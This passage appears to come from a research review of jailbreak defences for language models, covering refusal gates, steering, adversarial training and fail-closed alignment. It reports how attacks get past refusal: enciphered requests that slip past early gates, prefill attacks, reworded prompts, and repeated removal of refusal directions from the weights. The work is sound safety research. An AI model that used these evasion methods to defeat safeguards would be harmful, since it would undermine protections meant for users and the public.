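| Suffixes tuned against | No defence | Gate | Always on |
|---|---|---|---|
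| The undefended model | 16% | 5% | not tested |
| The steered model | 16% | 12% | 5% |

The steering still worked when it was always on, but the gated version lost most of its benefit. The new suffixes happened to lower the detector's scores, so the gate applied the steering in fewer layers. The formula gives (12 − 5) / (16 − 5), so the effect was like missing about 64 percent of the attacks completely. Across three runs and 300 total requests, the gap between the two versions was wider, at 15.3 percent with the gate and 2.3 percent with always-on steering. But with always-on steering, the model refused 69 percent of harmless prompts, so Bosco and Srinivasan treat it as a diagnostic, not a usable defence.

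A conditional defence can also fail after the gate opens. Lengthening the replies in the Falcon-Mamba comparison from 64 to 256 tokens raised the success rate of the first family of jailbreaks from 5 to 17.5 percent, and that of role-play jailbreaks from 30 to 55 percent. Most of the longer replies were also incoherent, and no tested steering strength both blocked the attacks and kept the text readable.

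CAST did worse in the same study. It used the same detector, but its refusal vector came from the residual stream. With weaker steering, 41 percent of attacks succeeded. With stronger steering, the judge scored every attack as a success, but it counted broken text as compliance, and only 9.5 percent of the replies were coherent.

Returning a fixed refusal whenever the detector fires avoids this problem, because the length of the reply no longer matters. It also protected Falcon-Mamba as well as the steering did on short replies. The quality of the defence then depends almost entirely on the detector.

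### Looking harmless at one layer

*Closing the Activation-Cone Blind Spot* (Mitra, 2026) examines gates that compare an activation at one layer with a harmless reference, such as a typical direction or a region of activation space. It argues that, in general, such a gate stays shut whenever the activation at that layer matches the reference, even if the input is harmful. Checking again at every token does not help if the activation keeps matching the reference.

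If the gate g depends only on the activation at layer 7, it must make the same decision for any two prompts with the same activation there, however much they differ elsewhere. This does not show that an attacker can produce such a match while the model still understands the request well enough to help. The paper's experiments do not show it either, because in November 2026 Mitra reported errors in the evaluation code that left the results unsupported.

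Harm should be harder to hide from a gate that checks several layers. To give the attacker a useful answer, the model must process the meaning of the request somewhere, which may leave traces at other layers even if one looks normal. In *Revisiting JBShield* (2026), a single-layer detector failed against an attack built for it, while a detector that compared the refusal signal across layers limited the strongest adaptive attacker to a 7 percent success rate.

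### Refusal that depends on an early signal

A model's own refusal can be conditional too. In the circuits Frank traced, later heads contribute less to refusal if a gate head in the middle layers does not respond. He tested how that head responds to sensitive or harmful requests written in a substitution cipher, which replaces each letter with another.

He measured the strength of the model's detection signal and repeated the necessity and sufficiency tests on the gate. This time he scored the tests by changes along a detection direction and ignored whether each change was positive or negative, so the percentages are not comparable with his earlier ones. All three measures fell:

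| Model | Detection signal | Gate's necessity | Gate's sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −66% | −70% | −35% |
| Phi-4-mini | −88% | −99% | −86% |
| Gemma-2-2B | −70% | −99% | −86% |

The models mostly tried to decode the enciphered requests or treated them as puzzles, and seldom refused. In Phi-4-mini, the requests looked harmless at layer 13, where the gate is. The detection signal rose above its level for harmless requests only in layers 24 to 29, too late for the gate to use. Frank's data cannot show whether this late rise means that the model had worked out what the request said or is a by-product of handling a cipher.

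To check whether the missing gate signal mattered, he copied the gate's activation from the plain version of each request into the enciphered run. Phi-4-mini then refused 58 of 120 requests, up from none, according to an automated count. This seems to conflict with his earlier finding that removing the gate barely reduced refusals of plain requests. Both results make sense if a readable request can reach the later heads by several routes and the cipher weakens all of them. The gate's signal would then be enough to start a refusal in about half the enciphered cases, although the model can refuse plain requests without it.

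The same repair produced no refusals in Qwen3-8B, even when Frank restored ten heads together. But Qwen had refused few of the requests in plain text, so there was little refusal to restore. Frank also tested mainly one cipher, and other encodings may affect the gate differently.

Frank recommends that developers avoid relying on one early representation and test whether deeper detectors can catch what an early one misses, though he did not build a deeper one. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* found that refusal collapses late in some reasoning models, so guardrails that rely on a model's written reasoning can also be fragile.

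### Gates that open by mistake

A gate can make harmful errors without any attacker. *Residual Paving* (Hinkley and Najafirad, 2026) studies a learned gate, or router, that switches refusal off for a chosen set of prompts, the opposite of a defence's job. The router uses the first four layers of Gemma-3-4B-IT to detect these prompts, then turns on edits in later layers that replace the refusal with a safe, reframed answer. It should stay shut on all other harmful prompts, so the model refuses as usual.

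The edits worked on the chosen set, where refusals fell from 88.6 to 4 percent. But refusals also fell on 98 other harmful prompts, from 81.6 to 65.3 percent (80 refusals to 64). The 95 percent intervals for these two rates overlap slightly, but both rates come from the same prompts, so the difference is somewhat more convincing than the overlap suggests.

Hinkley and Najafirad then replaced the router's decisions with the correct labels and left the edits unchanged. The refusal rate on the other harmful prompts necessarily returned to 81.6 percent, because the correct labels keep the edits off for those prompts. The test therefore shows that routing errors caused the loss, but it does not measure how safe the edits would be on a prompt they were not meant for. Correct labels also improved a combined score for harmless behaviour and refusals of harmful prompts in all six models tested, by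 4.6 to 50.7 percentage points.

One possible reason for the errors is that the training data had only 192 harmful prompts on which the router should stay shut, compared with 1,000 harmless ones. In a defence, the dangerous mistake is for the gate to stay shut during an attack, while opening too often mainly causes over-refusal. In this system, opening too often is dangerous because it removes refusals the model would have made by itself.

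### Fixing the reference before the attack

Defenders can base the gate on signals that survive an attack. Yin, Han and Li built a detector from such signals, and it recognised many jailbreaks that the model failed to refuse. Defenders can also take the measurement before the attack can affect it, when the attack comes late in the text.

In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the opening of the model's reply, and the model continues it. In *J-Anchor*, Yang, Zhao and Li (2026) tracked refusal and harmfulness through the supplied text and into the model's own words. They used the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a change in a middle layer would affect the scores of output words. The refusal directions favour words such as "sorry" and "cannot", and the harmfulness direction favours words such as "illegal" and "dangerous".

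The table gives average scores in layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, in standard deviations above the average for harmless text:

| Signal | Start of supplied text | End of supplied text | Model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, 383 successful attacks | 1.57 | 0.72 | 0.23 |
| Refusal, 189 failed attacks | 2.16 | 1.66 | 1.58 |
| Harmfulness, successful attacks | 1.55 | 1.30 | 1.15 |
| Harmfulness, failed attacks | 1.56 | 1.57 | 1.80 |

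Refusal faded much faster than harmfulness in the successful attacks, a pattern the researchers call refusal-state erosion. Erosion is only part of the difference between success and failure. Refusal was already 0.59 lower in the successful attacks than in the failed ones at the start of the supplied text, so some requests evidently met weaker refusal from the beginning. The gap grew to 0.94 by the end.

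Their defence, also called J-Anchor, tries to restore what the model loses:

1. It measures refusal and harmfulness at the marker that opens the model's turn, before any supplied text.
2. It takes the larger of the two scores in each of three layers and opens the gate if the average exceeds 0.75.
3. It sets a target for refusal, equal to ρ times the larger of the two scores at the marker, where ρ is a fixed strength.
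4. It raises refusal to the target wherever the score falls short. Once the model is writing its own words, it does so only if refusal has also dropped below its level at the marker.

If ρ is 2 and the scores at the marker are 1.0 for refusal and 1.5 for harmfulness, the target is 2 × 1.5 = 3. If refusal later falls to 0.7, J-Anchor adds 2.3. The strength α in the general formula now varies with how much refusal is missing. The supplied text comes after the marker, so it cannot alter the target.

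Yang and colleagues compared J-Anchor with CAST on 313 harmful requests, each with a long supplied opening. The last two columns show over-refusal on a separate set of harmless requests:

| Model | Attack success, no defence | CAST | J-Anchor | Over-refusal, no defence | J-Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90.4% | 86.9% | 0.3% | 7.6% | 7.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 92.3% | 77.6% | 0.0% | 12.0% | 16.0% |
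| Qwen3.5-4B | 91.7% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 6.0% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 11.5% | 4.0% | 5.6% |

CAST may have failed here even if its gate worked, because a refusal vector of fixed strength can be too weak to stop an attack. An always-on vector of this kind still let 67.7 to 93.9 percent of the attacks succeed.

J-Anchor depends heavily on including harmfulness at the marker in its target. Leaving it out raised the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B from 0.3 to 44.4 percent. Removing the gate barely changed attack success, but it cut Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 87 to 43 percent. An always-on version would therefore cause a serious loss of accuracy that counting refusals would not reveal.

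The gate still has the weakness that the formula predicts. In another test, an attacking model escalated its requests over 100 conversations with Qwen3.5-4B, adapted to the replies, and then supplied the opening of the final answer. The gate opened in 84 conversations, and only one of those ended in a harmful reply. It never opened in the other 16, and 13 of those did. The undefended model's success rate was 89 percent, so the formula predicts

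0.16 × 0.89 + 0.84 × (1/84) = 0.15

The actual rate was 14 percent, and nearly all of it came from the gate's misses.

J-Anchor's reference is also safe only from text that comes after the marker. An attack in the user's message comes earlier and can change the scores J-Anchor uses to set its target. When another model reworded the requests to get past refusal, 21 of 100 attacks succeeded against J-Anchor without any supplied opening, compared with 58 on the undefended model. The gate missed only 11 of the 100, so at least 10 attacks succeeded even though it opened. This fits the finding in *HARC* that such rewording can reverse the harmfulness signal, which would also lower the target. Yang and colleagues tuned these prompts against the undefended model, so an attacker who designed prompts with J-Anchor in mind might do better.

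## Do always-on and redundant defences hold up better?

An always-on defence has no detector that can miss an attack. Most such defences are added to the model's weights by further training, so they affect every input. They block most existing attacks, and the best keep a model refusing after an attacker removes its main refusal direction. They do worse against attacks tuned to the defended model, and several make the model refuse many harmless requests. There is no good evidence that any of them survives further training by an attacker.

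Steering can also be always-on, as in head competition steering and Redarc Labs' always-on defence. But anyone who downloads the model can leave the steering out, because unlike a change to the weights, it doesn't come with the model.

### Circuit breakers and adaptive tests

Circuit breakers, introduced by Zou and colleagues in 2024, are an early trained defence. The training redirects the internal states that would lead to a harmful answer, so that the model produces nonsense even if an attack gets past its refusal. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) defeated 12 defences, including circuit breakers, with adaptive attacks that succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of them.

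Most of those defences were first published with attack success rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues blame the original tests, which either reused fixed sets of known attacks or ran standard attacks with little computing power and without adapting them to the defence. A model can pass such a test by learning what the known attacks look like.

Many researchers now re-optimise a standard attack by running it again on the defended model. This fits the attack's wording to that model, but its method still takes no account of the defence. Re-optimising is a harder test than using a fixed collection of attacks, but an easier one than a true adaptive attack. Most of the results below come from fixed or re-optimised attacks, so a determined attacker could achieve at least as much as they show.

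### Training without the refusal direction

Refusal feature adversarial training, or ReFAT, prepares a model for the loss of its refusal direction. *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* recomputes the direction every four training steps, from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. It then removes the direction at every layer for a random share of the harmful requests and trains the model to refuse them anyway. If that share is p, the quantity that training reduces is

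L = p · L(refuse, direction removed) + (1 − p) · L(refuse, direction intact) + L(help with harmless requests)

Each L on the right is the model's error in predicting the desired reply. The finished model runs normally, with nothing removed.

The method relies on the earlier finding that many attacks weaken the refusal direction. Removing this direction during training substitutes for running an attack and takes less compute. The paper also argues that removal comes close to the worst possible disturbance of the activations, but the evidence is weak because it compares the refusal direction with 99 random vectors, and a random vector in a space of thousands of dimensions seldom affects refusal much.

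The table gives attack success rates before and after training, averaged over three judges. The last row shows the share of harmless but harmful-sounding requests that the model answered:

| Test | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial suffixes (GCG) | 27.1% → 13.3% | 63.5% → 16.6% | 61.4% → 11.6% |
| Rewording by another model (PAIR) | 29.9% → 11.5% | 69.7% → 21.8% | 38.4% → 8.8% |
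| Refusal direction removed | 53.3% → 10.4% | 85.6% → 21.1% | 92.8% → 18.8% |
| Harmless requests answered | 97.2% → 97.6% | 92.4% → 88.4% | 89.2% → 88.7% |

The improvement comes from the removal step. When the researchers trained Llama-3-8B on the same refusals with the direction left in place, suffix attacks still succeeded 28.3 percent of the time and direction-removal attacks 50.8 percent. General knowledge scores stayed within 1 point of the original in all three models. Over-refusal may be worse than the test results suggest, because the training data included 150 requests from the same collection as the test.

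ReFAT imitates attacks during training by removing one average refusal direction, but this does not imitate every attack. Some suffixes still worked on the trained Llama model by making it switch to Italian or slang, while the harmless requests used to compute the direction were mostly in standard English. The tests used existing attacks at their default settings, and none was designed to defeat ReFAT.

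### Training against attacks that keep changing

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense, or R2D2, trains on attacks themselves. It keeps a pool of adversarial suffixes and re-optimises some of them against the current model at every step. The model then learns to avoid the harmful replies and to give a standard refusal, while ordinary chat data is meant to keep it useful:

L = L(chat) + 0.5 · L(avoid harmful reply) + 0.5 · L(give refusal)

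Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, followed Mistral-7B through 500 steps of this training. They tested saved versions, or checkpoints, with a fixed set of suffixes and then with attacks re-optimised for each checkpoint, which they call adaptive. They also counted refusals of harmless requests that sound harmful, and had three people rate the replies to 60 other harmless requests:

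| Training step | Fixed suffixes | Re-optimised suffixes | Re-optimised AutoDAN | Harmless requests refused | Replies at least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 100 | 0% | not tested | not tested | 100% | not tested |
| 250 | 3.5% | 41.5% | 15.8% | 66.4% | 63.3% |
| 500 | 25.0% | 61.3% | 27.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% |

AutoDAN is an attack that produces readable text instead of the strings of symbols typical of GCG.

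No checkpoint in the table is both safe and useful. At step 50, the model scored perfectly only because it refused everything. As it became useful again, attacks began to work, and testing with a fixed set of suffixes greatly understated how well. At step 250, the fixed suffixes succeeded 3.5 percent of the time, about a twelfth of the rate for re-optimised ones.

A second copy of Mistral-7B received only ordinary chat training. Fixed suffixes succeeded against it 50 to 59 percent of the time between steps 50 and 500, so R2D2 gave some protection against those suffixes even at the end. Lan and colleagues did not run re-optimised attacks on the second copy, so it is unknown how much of R2D2's advantage would survive them.

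### What it means that the control point moved

Lan and colleagues also looked for the best place in the model to control refusal. They computed a difference-in-means direction for each candidate layer at five token positions near the end of the prompt. They discarded any direction whose removal changed the replies to harmless prompts too much, then ranked the rest:

score = (effect of adding it to harmless prompts) + (effect of removing it from harmful prompts) − (change in harmless replies)

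The first term measures how closely the harmless prompts come to resemble harmful ones inside the model. The second measures the reverse.

Up to step 100, the best direction was in layer 23 or 24 of 32. At steps 250 and 500, it was in layer 0, the first layer. The best direction's score had also fallen from about 1.9 to 1.1, mostly because adding the direction to harmless prompts no longer made them look much like harmful ones (0.20, down from 0.97).

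Directions in the late layers could still separate harmful from harmless prompts, but removing them disturbed harmless replies too much to pass the limit, probably because refusal there had become mixed up with ordinary answering. Layer 0 was a poor option but the best one left, so its selection does not mean that the model now decides to refuse in its first layer.

Finding the best direction in an early layer doesn't show that a model is safe either. In the copy with ordinary chat training, the best direction was already in an early layer by step 50, when fixed suffixes succeeded half the time.

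Removing the layer 0 direction had a surprising effect. A model normally refuses less without its refusal direction, but the late R2D2 checkpoints refused more. These are the results at step 500:

| Removed from layer 0 | Fixed suffixes | Harmless requests refused | Replies at least partly helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 25.0% | 22.8% | 86.7% |
| Best direction | 0.3% | 36.4% | 71.7% |
| Three directions | 0% | 96.8% | 38.3% |

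The direction may carry something the model needs to answer, in which case it works against refusal, or R2D2 may have made refusal the model's default response to any disturbance. Removing random directions from the same layer would help distinguish these explanations, but Lan and colleagues do not report doing this. Attack success might have fallen partly because the removal damaged the suffixes, which work only with precise wording, but that cannot explain why the model refused nearly all the harmless requests.

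R2D2 also did not spread refusal over more directions. Lan and colleagues stacked the directions from all the candidate layers and positions and computed the effective rank, which shows how many independent directions the stack really contains:

effective rank = exp(−Σ qᵢ log qᵢ)

Here qᵢ is the share of the total strength along the i-th independent direction. Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 95 and 5 percent give 1.22. The measured value stayed near 1.24 throughout training. Large vectors dominate this measure, so it could miss a weak second pathway.

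In the ReFAT experiments, a Mistral-7B model trained with R2D2 still gave harmful replies 44.6 percent of the time when its refusal direction was removed, about twice the rate with ReFAT. This result is consistent with the low rank. Training against changing suffixes evidently does not enable a model to refuse reliably without its main refusal direction. But the detailed account of how a model changes during R2D2 training comes from one run of one model, and others may develop differently.

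### Repairing the heads behind one attack

A developer who knows which heads an attack uses can try to fix only those. Park, Park and Kang (*ASGUARD*, 2025) did this for a jailbreak that exploits grammatical tense. They traced the components involved in successful and failed attacks, and selected the attention heads that appeared only in the successes. Zeroing these heads in Llama-3.1-8B lowered the attack's success rate from 42 to 29 percent, compared with a drop of only 1 or 2 points from zeroing random heads. The selected heads therefore act as compliance heads under this attack.

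ASGuard goes further than zeroing. It first learns a multiplier for each number in the selected heads' output, chosen to make the model refuse. It then trains the whole model to refuse with the multipliers in place, so the model must learn to refuse without relying on the heads' usual output. Finally, it discards the multipliers and keeps the new weights.

| Model | Tense attack | Harmless requests refused | General knowledge score |
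|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% → 8% | 28.9% → 66.8% | 68.2 → 68.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51% → 8% | 12.9% → 70.5% | 74.2 → 74.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 38% → 19% | 70.5% → 88.0% | 72.2 → 72.2 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 28% → 9% | 43.5% → 69.2% | 60.5 → 60.6 |

Park and colleagues describe ASGuard as minimising over-refusal, but the third column shows a large rise in every model. The test deliberately uses harmless requests that sound harmful, so over-refusal would rise less in everyday use. Even so, Qwen2.5-7B went from refusing about one in eight of these requests to more than two in three.

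The increase also makes ASGuard's success against other attacks hard to interpret. In Llama-3.1-8B, the success rate of adversarial suffixes fell from 15 to 1 percent, and that of an attack based on logical notation fell from 30 to about 15 percent. The repair may have strengthened refusal of harmful requests in general, or it may just have made the model more likely to refuse any request, harmful or not. The main result may also be too favourable, because Park and colleagues used rewordings of the same 100 requests to find the heads, train the multipliers and measure success.

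In the same comparison, the effects of circuit breakers varied by model. They stopped the tense attack completely in Llama-3.1-8B, but the model then refused 84.8 percent of the difficult harmless requests. They changed little in Qwen2.5-7B, where the attack still succeeded 47 percent of the time and over-refusal stayed at 13 percent.

### Spreading refusal over more heads

Huang and colleagues tried to make refusal less dependent on any particular attention head. Their method, attention head dropout, switches off each head with probability 0.5 while the model trains on refusals, and doubles the output of the others to keep the total about the same. All heads stay on while the model trains on harmless requests.

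An invented example shows why this should spread refusal across heads. Suppose a model refuses when its refusal signal is above 1.5, and each head is off half the time. If one head supplies a signal of 4, the model fails to refuse half the time. If four heads supply 1 each, doubled to 2 when they are on, any one of them is enough, so the model fails only when all four are off, or one time in 16. Training therefore rewards the four-head arrangement.

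Huang and colleagues tested four attacks on two Llama and two Qwen models. Before the training, the attacks succeeded between 38 and 100 percent of the time. Afterwards, none succeeded more than 2 percent of the time on Llama 2, Llama 3 or the first Qwen model, but they succeeded up to 21 percent of the time on Qwen 2. Over-refusal changed by less than 2.5 points in every model, on the same difficult requests where ASGuard caused large increases. General knowledge scores fell by at most 1.2 points.

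In the trained models, harmful replies also rose much more slowly as the researchers removed more heads, which suggests that the training did spread refusal. It is less clear that this spreading caused the resistance to jailbreaks, because the researchers did not compare these models with one trained on the same data with all heads on. The extra refusal examples alone might account for some of the gain. All four attacks, including one named "Adaptive", were existing methods that did not account for the dropout.

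More heads do not necessarily mean more pathways, since they may all write along the same refusal direction. Huang and colleagues did not test whether erasing that direction stops their trained models from refusing.

### Training several pathways

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026) addresses this weakness. Engineers call a system fail-closed if it stays safe when part of it breaks, like a gate that locks when the power fails. Current chat models are fail-open, since losing one direction is usually enough to stop them from refusing.

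Their training repeats three steps, up to ten times:

1. Use gradients to find a direction whose removal stops the current model from refusing.
2. Add it to a list and remove every direction on the list from the activations.
3. Train the model to refuse harmful requests in this state, while keeping its replies to harmless requests close to the original ones.

The removal in step 2 extends the earlier formula for one direction:

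x′ = x − QQᵀx

The columns of Q are unit vectors at right angles to one another that span all the listed directions. If the list contains (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), an activation of (3, 4, 5) becomes (0, 0, 5), and the model has to learn to produce refusals from the third dimension alone. ReFAT removes only the latest direction, so the model could in principle go back to an older one.

The table shows average success rates over six attacks, three of which the researchers re-optimised for each defended model. The third column gives the more damaging of two ways to find and remove one refusal direction from the finished model:

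| Model | Six attacks, average | One direction removed | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% → 1.0% | 66.5% → 1.5% | 72% → 46% |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.9% → 0.5% | 93.0% → 17.0% | 98% → 92% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 40.9% → 1.1% | 93.0% → 1.5% | 98% → 88% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.5% → 4.6% | 60.0% → 0.0% | 100% → 76% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 28.5% → 1.1% | not tested | 94% → 96% |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 46.0% → 1.9% | not tested | 94% → 100% |

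The last column is based on only 50 requests, so each one counts for 2 points. As with ReFAT, the training data included other requests from the same collection. The loss was still large in Llama 2 and Gemma 2 9B.

Defences without multiple pathways can also stop attacks written as text. Across the first five models, these attacks succeeded an average of 2.1 percent of the time after latent adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist harmful disturbances of its activations, and 1.6 percent after fail-closed training, a difference that could be chance. The two defences differed much more when the attacker could change activations, which a developer who tested only prompts would have missed. Removing one direction produced harmful replies up to 51.5 percent of the time in Llama 3 8B after latent adversarial training, and up to 17 percent after fail-closed training.

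Repeated attempts still help the attacker. When Coalson and Hong allowed up to 7,200 random variations of each request, at least one variation worked for 14 percent of requests in Llama 2 7B and 12 percent in Gemma 2 2B, down from 98 and 82 percent in the original models.

### Whether the pathways are independent

Adding a direction to harmless requests cannot show that the direction forms an independent pathway. Coalson and Hong added the ten listed directions to the trained Llama 3 8B one at a time, and five of them made it refuse more than 20 percent of harmless requests. But they also trained a comparison model, removing only the newest direction in each round, and five of its directions passed the same test.

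After all ten directions were removed, attacks succeeded 97 percent of the time on the comparison model but only 1 percent of the time on the fail-closed model. Nothing outside those directions could sustain refusal in the comparison model, even though the directions had looked separate.

The 1 percent result shows that the fail-closed model can refuse without any of the ten directions, but not that the ten can replace one another, because whatever sustains refusal after their removal must lie outside the list. Training had also prepared the model for this kind of removal. When Coalson and Hong searched the finished model again, they found a single new direction whose removal raised the success rate to 17 percent, far more than removing all ten old ones did. Refusal had apparently come to depend on a different direction, and an attacker would search for the current one.

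A better test of redundancy would keep one pathway at a time and remove the others. If each pathway could sustain refusal alone, the model would have full backups. If refusal weakened steadily as more pathways were removed, their effects would merely add up, as they seemed to for the nearly independent directions in Wollschläger and colleagues' experiments.

Other results suggest that the pathways share some weaknesses. Only the first five directions were noticeably active on harmful requests. Suffixes weakened all five by 10 to 15 percent. Two attacks that use readable text weakened the first two by 53 to 58 percent and the other three by 25 to 45 percent. As Coalson and Hong emphasise, no attack suppressed all five completely, which probably explains why most attacks failed. But every attack they measured weakened all five at once, so the pathways do not fail independently.

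Prefill attacks exposed a more serious shared weakness. They succeeded more than 83 percent of the time against the trained Llama 3 8B, the model against which ordinary jailbreaks had succeeded least often. Its pathways may all act mainly before the reply begins, in which case having several would not help once the reply is under way. Against the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5 14B, prefill attacks succeeded at most 5.5 percent of the time.

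The results were more encouraging when neurons were removed. Before fail-closed training, Coalson and Hong could remove enough safety-related neurons in three of four models to reach an attack success rate of at least 85 percent while lowering general accuracy by less than 8 percent. After the training, reaching that rate lowered accuracy by about 19 percent. The success rates are based on how replies begin, so some may count nonsense as compliance, but the attacker is still left with a less capable model.

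### Direct editing of the weights

Removing a direction is equivalent to editing the weights, so ReFAT and fail-closed training offer real protection against the simplest edits. But a more patient attacker can remove one direction, compute a new one from the altered model, and remove that too.

Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, tested repeated removal on Llama-3-8B-Instruct against trained defences including circuit breakers and ReFAT. It succeeded 58 percent of the time against the strongest of them. They did not test fail-closed training, although its design makes repeated removal the most relevant test for it.

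Muhamed and colleagues also built a defence that edits the model's weights without retraining. It repurposes a few MLP neurons that have little effect on the output. When the activation along the refusal direction is strong, these neurons add a much larger vector at right angles to that direction. An attacker who uses the difference-in-means method then gets a direction that points mostly towards this decoy, and removing that direction should leave most of the refusal signal in place.

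Against attackers who removed only one direction, the decoy cut the success rate from 85 to 1.8 percent. Against an automated weight-editing tool, it cut the rate from 88.7 to 18 percent. It did slightly worse than the best trained defence against repeated removal, which succeeded 65 percent of the time, because an attacker who has removed the decoy can find the real signal with a new calculation.

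A related method hides the refusal signal by replacing it with random stand-ins and adjusting the later layers to use them. Truong (2026) reports in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* that this raised refusal scores after an attack by only 2.16 points in Llama-3-8B. It raised them by 14.70 points in Gemma-2-9B, but that model also lost more usefulness.

None of these results covers an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Muhamed and colleagues exclude such an attacker, and removing directions is a poor substitute for testing fine-tuning, which can change every weight. The earlier results from Che and colleagues on tampering and from Zhao and colleagues on fine-tuning give little reason to expect these defences to withstand it.

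Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker never had the original model. If a developer adds a defence to a model that people have already downloaded, an attacker can avoid the defence by using the old copy.
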